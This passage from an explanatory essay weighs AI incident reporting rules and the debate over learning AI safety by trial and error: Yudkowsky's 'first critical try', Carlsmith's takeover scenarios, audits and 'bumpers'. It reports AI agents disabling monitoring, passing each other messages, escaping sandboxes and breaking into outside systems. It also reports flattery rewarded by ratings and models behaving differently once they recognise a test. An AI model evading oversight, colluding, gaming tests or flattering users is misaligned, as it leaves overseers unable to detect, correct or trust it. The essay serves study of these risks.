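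According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's own October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But disclosing too little is legally risky too, because the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

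Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including dams, railways and pesticides. They found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems, lists both early warning and accountability among its aims. For general-purpose models, the Commission has tried to reduce the conflict by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the reported facts.

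Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be needed. Aviation has separate systems, and its protection for pilots who report mistakes doesn't cover accidents. If OpenAI had reported the June alert, a safe harbour on similar terms would have protected it, but not from a lawsuit over the breach. That seems a reasonable compromise, because it rewards a company for reporting a problem before anyone is harmed.

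### Secrecy and shared lessons

Incident reports can also help attackers by describing weaknesses that other companies haven't fixed. SB 53 deals with this by keeping the reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names.

Keeping incident reports confidential protects secrets but makes it harder for other developers to learn from them. OpenAI's public announcement of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report, Anthropic would have had no such prompt, and a yearly summary would have come months too late.

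Wei and Heim distinguish between security vulnerabilities, which can be risky to share, and safety hazards, which others need to know about. Most AI incidents involve both. OpenAI could have kept secret which software flaw the agents had used and still warned other companies that agents facing impossible tasks were looking for ways out of the sandbox.

### Open models and public databases

All these rules focus on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's legislators chose this focus to avoid burdening smaller firms. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent will be. They would also consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power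 a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

If a small company runs an agent on a model whose weights someone else published, a failure may go without a useful report. SB 53 doesn't require the small company to report because it didn't train the model, and the original developer can't see how others use the weights. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model, with tools that make reporting easier.

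Public databases could fill part of this gap because anyone can contribute to them. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, volunteers submit cases and editors choose which to publish. But Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Such contributors can't see a company's internal logs, so they couldn't have recorded Anthropic's break-ins before the company disclosed them.

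Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined have reporting systems besides independent databases. Information about pesticide harm comes from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres, since no single group sees all of it. AI users could provide similar information, but not every developer gives them a way to report harm, and the existing forms don't always include a question about what happened.

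## When can trial and error not be relied on?

Better incident reports help developers learn from failures that people can see and survive. Critics of trial and error argue that an AI failure could go unnoticed or be impossible to recover from, or that new models could arrive faster than anyone learns from the old ones.

### The first critical try

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that developers must align superintelligence on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to apply the lesson. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and aligning it means getting it to act as its developers intend.

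Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so nobody could undo the mistake. AI developers could also lose their means of correction, because they can roll back a model only while they still control it. OpenAI has already reported that some of its internal agents were able to disable monitoring.

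NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, had vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics. Yudkowsky argues that its engineers had learned a great deal, but not enough to prevent the loss, and that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its valves.

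Developers also have to learn from AI that is too weak to take over, and such an AI has little reason to try. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in the online notes to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a country that tests whether Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

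### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a "first critical try", where failure would be final, is not necessarily likely to fail. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in one sense, because a person who dies of poison learns nothing from it, but the chance of poison is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the claim that weaker AI is too different from superintelligence to teach developers enough.

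Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first time AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that it could disempower all humans if it tried.

| Kind of advantage | What would let AI take over | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could do it alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs could do it by working together | Relying less on AIs to guard other AIs, and stopping them from coordinating |
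| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Little that is easy, since blocking communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Containing each attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid giving any single AI a unilateral advantage, but perhaps only by using some AIs to restrain others. Those AIs could then have an advantage if they coordinated. Keeping them from coordinating may be difficult, as OpenAI found when its agents left each other messages.

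Trial and error works best against failures that are correlated over the long term. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have contained the first before the second gets out, but they probably won't have if the escapes are two days apart. Escape attempts could cluster during a war or a natural disaster, or because other AIs saw the first attempt begin. The danger therefore depends on how long recovery takes compared with the time between failures.

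An AI's chance of a successful takeover would probably rise gradually from one model to the next, so people may not recognise the point at which ordinary testing has to stop.

### How much weaker models can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that people can learn something about it beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he never claimed they would learn nothing, only that they would not learn enough.

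In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, AI safety researcher Sam Marks recast this as a disagreement about quantities. He assumes that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker models can substantially reduce that chance. How much preparation helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker models, how well they use that time, and how closely those models resemble the stronger ones.

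For example, if a technology must pass through five dangerous steps, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If what developers learn from the first step halves the risk at each of the other four, the total falls to about 27%, even if later steps bring no further reductions. If the lessons don't carry over, it stays at 41%. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the lessons carry over.

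Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects the lessons to carry over. In the discussion of his *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he describes a long series of models, each slightly more capable and more widely used than the last. To hide its aims throughout, a model would have to be perfect at deception while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see failures of growing size. If disaster still followed, he says, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

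Other participants were not reassured. They argued that a competent AI would not attempt a hopeless takeover, so the fixes that worked on earlier models would not be properly tested until a takeover could succeed. Some also pointed out that developers already see growing failures and patch them without fixing the underlying cause. The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Serious failures appeared well before a catastrophe, as Barak predicted, but OpenAI treated its July outage as a fault in one service and resumed testing a few days before the Hugging Face breach.

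Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies more modestly that the situation in which mistakes kill everyone does differ from the one in which they don't, but perhaps not in ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Barak also complains that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft without mentioning all the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

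Historical cases are not enough to determine how well alignment fixes will work on an AI that could take over, because nobody has tested alignment on one. Developers can measure how well a fix for one generation of existing models works on the next. Barak's optimism becomes harder to defend if fixes regularly fail on the next model, while continued success would be some evidence for it, though weaker evidence about a model that could take over.

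### Failures that training hides

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that developers should worry most about failures they cannot find by trial and error. Commercial pressure will usually push them to fix the problems they can see, because customers complain. But some of the usual fixes make problems harder to see. A model trained to earn higher ratings from people may learn to avoid mistakes, or to make mistakes that the raters don't notice.

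Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of those and teaches the model to hide the other 20. Raters now see no faults, but 40 remain, and raters will not find them in another round of the same training.

Wentworth also describes failures that occur because nobody asks the right question. Someone might ask an AI for plans for a cheap fusion generator and be satisfied when the plans work, only for others to discover later that the design makes it easy to build a bomb. The customer could have asked about bombs, but only if they had thought of it and could check the answer.

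Another researcher objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. Training on human ratings both fixes and hides problems, the researcher argued, so what matters is whether it fixes enough of them. There could be a wide range of worlds in between where more research on such methods makes the difference between success and failure. Wentworth replied that this range is probably narrow, because ordinary product development would already handle the easy cases.

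The objection's logic seems right. In the example above, the developer is better off with 40 faults than with 100, unless the hidden ones are much more dangerous or the clean results lead the company to expand too fast. The GPT-4o update shows how both effects can occur together. User ratings probably made the model more pleasant in many ordinary conversations, but they also rewarded flattery. The flattery soon became obvious, so the case doesn't show that training can hide a serious problem for long.

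### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, which a drug in a clinical trial or a fuselage in a test tank cannot do. In 2025 and 2026, several developers, including Anthropic with Mythos Preview, reported that their models sometimes recognised tests, and experiments suggested that this could change the models' behaviour.

This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that tests resemble real use. If a model can tell when it is being tested, even 3,000 tests without a failure do not limit how often it could fail in real use, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would not help.

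The closest precedent in engineering is probably the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the remedy is to gather evidence from real use.

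Limited internal release has an advantage over even a very realistic test because the work is real, though it still can't reproduce every condition. Staff can watch how an agent behaves when it could delete a colleague's files, but they can't safely give it a real chance to seize power.

Test awareness may sometimes make a model look less safe. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newest models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation. Developers would need to know what the models would have done if they had believed the situation was real, and the models' own accounts of this may be unreliable.

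### Learning more slowly than releasing

Among drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 that had a safety event, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years. Frontier AI models succeed one another much faster. A company that released four models every seven weeks would release about 125 in that time.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. Successive models from one company are often closely related, so evidence about one may apply to another. AI companies also gain experience much faster than drug companies. A popular model can answer more queries in a day than a typical drug has patients in a decade, and the company can record every exchange. An AI company may learn more about rare but immediate failures from a few weeks of heavy use than a drug company learns from several years of sales.

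Slow harms take just as long to appear when a technology has more users. If a chatbot makes people lonelier or less able to do their jobs over three years, researchers need three years to find out, and by then hardly anyone will still use the model they studied. Asbestos researchers faced the same problem when factories changed their dust controls faster than cancers could develop.

Investigations can also lag behind deployment. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system, and by then two newer models had been involved in similar break-ins. A company can address this by waiting for an investigation to finish before each expansion, instead of expanding on a set date. That would delay the company while its competitors kept releasing models, so a company acting alone has a strong reason not to do it.

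### Many copies of one model

When millions of people use the same model, they share its faults. This can help monitoring, because a fault that one user reports is a warning for everyone, as it was with the Comet. But a shared fault becomes dangerous when something triggers it everywhere at once.

Suppose hospitals use a model 10,000 times a day, and it makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 uses on average. If the errors are independent, about one will occur each day, and staff can investigate after the first few. If the error instead depends on a condition that affects every hospital on one day in 10,000, the average rate is the same, but there may be no errors for 27 years and then 10,000 in a day.

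Staged release offers little protection against the second kind of error unless the condition arises during an early stage and the developer catches the error before the next stage begins. Using several different models would limit the damage only if they did not share the fault. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives reason to doubt that the models' faults would be independent, and AI companies often train their models on similar data with similar methods.

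Publishing a model's weights creates a different problem because the developer can't recall the copies or require anyone to install a fix, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Each publication is therefore irreversible, even if the developer calls it a stage.

The best argument for publishing a model is that it lets many more people look for faults, including people the developer would never have invited. A company can get some of this benefit by giving outside researchers access first and publishing later. If published models trail the best closed ones by some months, the closed models can also serve as an early stage of deployment. This works only if the closed models' developers share what they find and defenders act on it before the published models catch up.

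### Two economic models of learning

Economists have formalised the question of whether caution means waiting or trying things out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when:

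extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is harmful, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the long-run loss from a disaster if it can't. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model, so if η is zero, the sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

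Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the technology can cause one. If μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 18% after one quiet year and 8% after ten. The best policy is therefore to begin with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speed up later. A faster-growing technology generally calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with its capabilities, while the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the much larger benefits to come. In Acemoglu and Lensman's published version (2024), this result holds only if the damage would be large.

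In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impossible, the government may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption. In its two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d.

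Let b be 1 and d be 4, and let the second period count for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose adoption is reversible and the probability is 30%. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society can then keep the technology only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. This exceeds the expected loss, so the experiment is worthwhile, and it remains so up to a probability of about 39%.

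Irreversibility also justifies more caution in Gans's model. If the probability of harm is 20%, full adoption is best when society can reverse it. When society can't, adopting about 69% in the first period is best under his payoff function. But if laboratory research had a 50% chance of revealing the harm regardless of how much the technology was used, it would be best to adopt nothing until the second period. The last two cases have the same danger and irreversibility, so the difference in first-period adoption comes entirely from how people learn about the harm.

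Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, though they add that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Their assumption fits slow harms better, because time does more than use to reveal them. Gans's assumption that heavy use reveals faults fits rare, immediate ones better, but his two-period model cannot represent a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

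Even where a company has to learn from use, it may not need a large release. OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's flattery with a small test, and Anthropic found Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour through use by its own staff. Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), a commentary for a general audience. He also wants governments to find ways to make AI adoption more reversible, which Acemoglu and Lensman's model would also support. Neither Gans's model nor theirs covers Yudkowsky's case, in which nobody survives to the second period.

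### Bumpers

Sam Bowman's Anthropic essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) defends trial and error for AI that is roughly as capable as a human expert. Bowman expects some attempts at alignment to fail, so he wants several largely independent ways to catch the failures, which he calls bumpers.

The developer trains a model and audits it repeatedly, for example by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining its internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer begins to release it and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, the developer goes back to looking for the cause.

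Bowman argues that a half-dozen well-built checks should be enough, because a model would have to evade all of them at once. If each check independently missed 30% of dangerous models, all six together would miss only about one in 1,400. This estimate again depends on the checks being independent. Several could fail together if, for instance, they all relied on the model being candid in its written reasoning.

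Repeated training and auditing can also weaken the checks. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and the audits miss one misaligned model in ten. About 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty produces an aligned model, the figure rises to about 66%. A developer whose models keep failing should therefore be more suspicious of the one that finally passes. The risk is even greater if each round of corrections trains the model to evade the audit. Bowman acknowledges this problem and says that with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

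He also expects the method to become unreliable once models are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety. He hopes developers will by then have trustworthy AI researchers to help them find something better. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because it moves the critical try to the point where people hand the work over to the AI researchers, which must already be trustworthy.

When Bowman wrote, thorough testing could have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment that Anthropic knew of. Since then, audits have missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview, but monitoring during internal use found it before general release, much as the plan intends. The later checks took months to catch the break-ins that occurred during hacking tests.

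### Resilience

Another defence, from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI affects society, even if its capabilities improve fast. A hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, staff and legal arrangements before it can depend on a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they recommend it as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI.

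If they are right, there is more time to learn than the weeks between model versions suggest. Slow adoption would work like an unplanned staged release. But it would protect people mainly from harms that depend on adoption. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which they did during a test, before any customer had changed its procedures to use them.

Resilience also takes preparation. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), notes that nuclear and public health agencies learned to coordinate their emergency responses over decades of practice. With AI, more severe failures and shorter response times could make learning this way unacceptable or impossible. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specific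 emergencies. An official could then spot, for example, that two companies each planned to wait for the other to act.

A registry can't list unforeseeable failures, but it could still help people respond to them, because many emergencies require the same things, such as knowing who can shut a model down and how to reach them at night.

### Which premises divide the two sides

Bowman and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions but share some premises. Both think that ordinary training could produce a dangerously misaligned model, and that developers don't understand alignment well enough to predict when it will. Bowman also expects early work on human-level AI to look more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

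They disagree about whether warning signs will appear while a failure is still survivable, and whether the fixes will keep working as models improve. They also disagree about what developers should do. Bowman thinks competition and weak regulation leave too little time to develop a reliable theory first, so developers should build the best checks they can. Yudkowsky thinks competent engineers would recognise that the project is beyond their abilities and refuse to attempt it.

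That last disagreement is partly political. Bowman's plan also needs time, because a developer may have to discard months of expensive training after a warning sign. He accepts that competition and regulation must allow for this. If rivals would not wait, a company with excellent checks could still release a model that had failed them.
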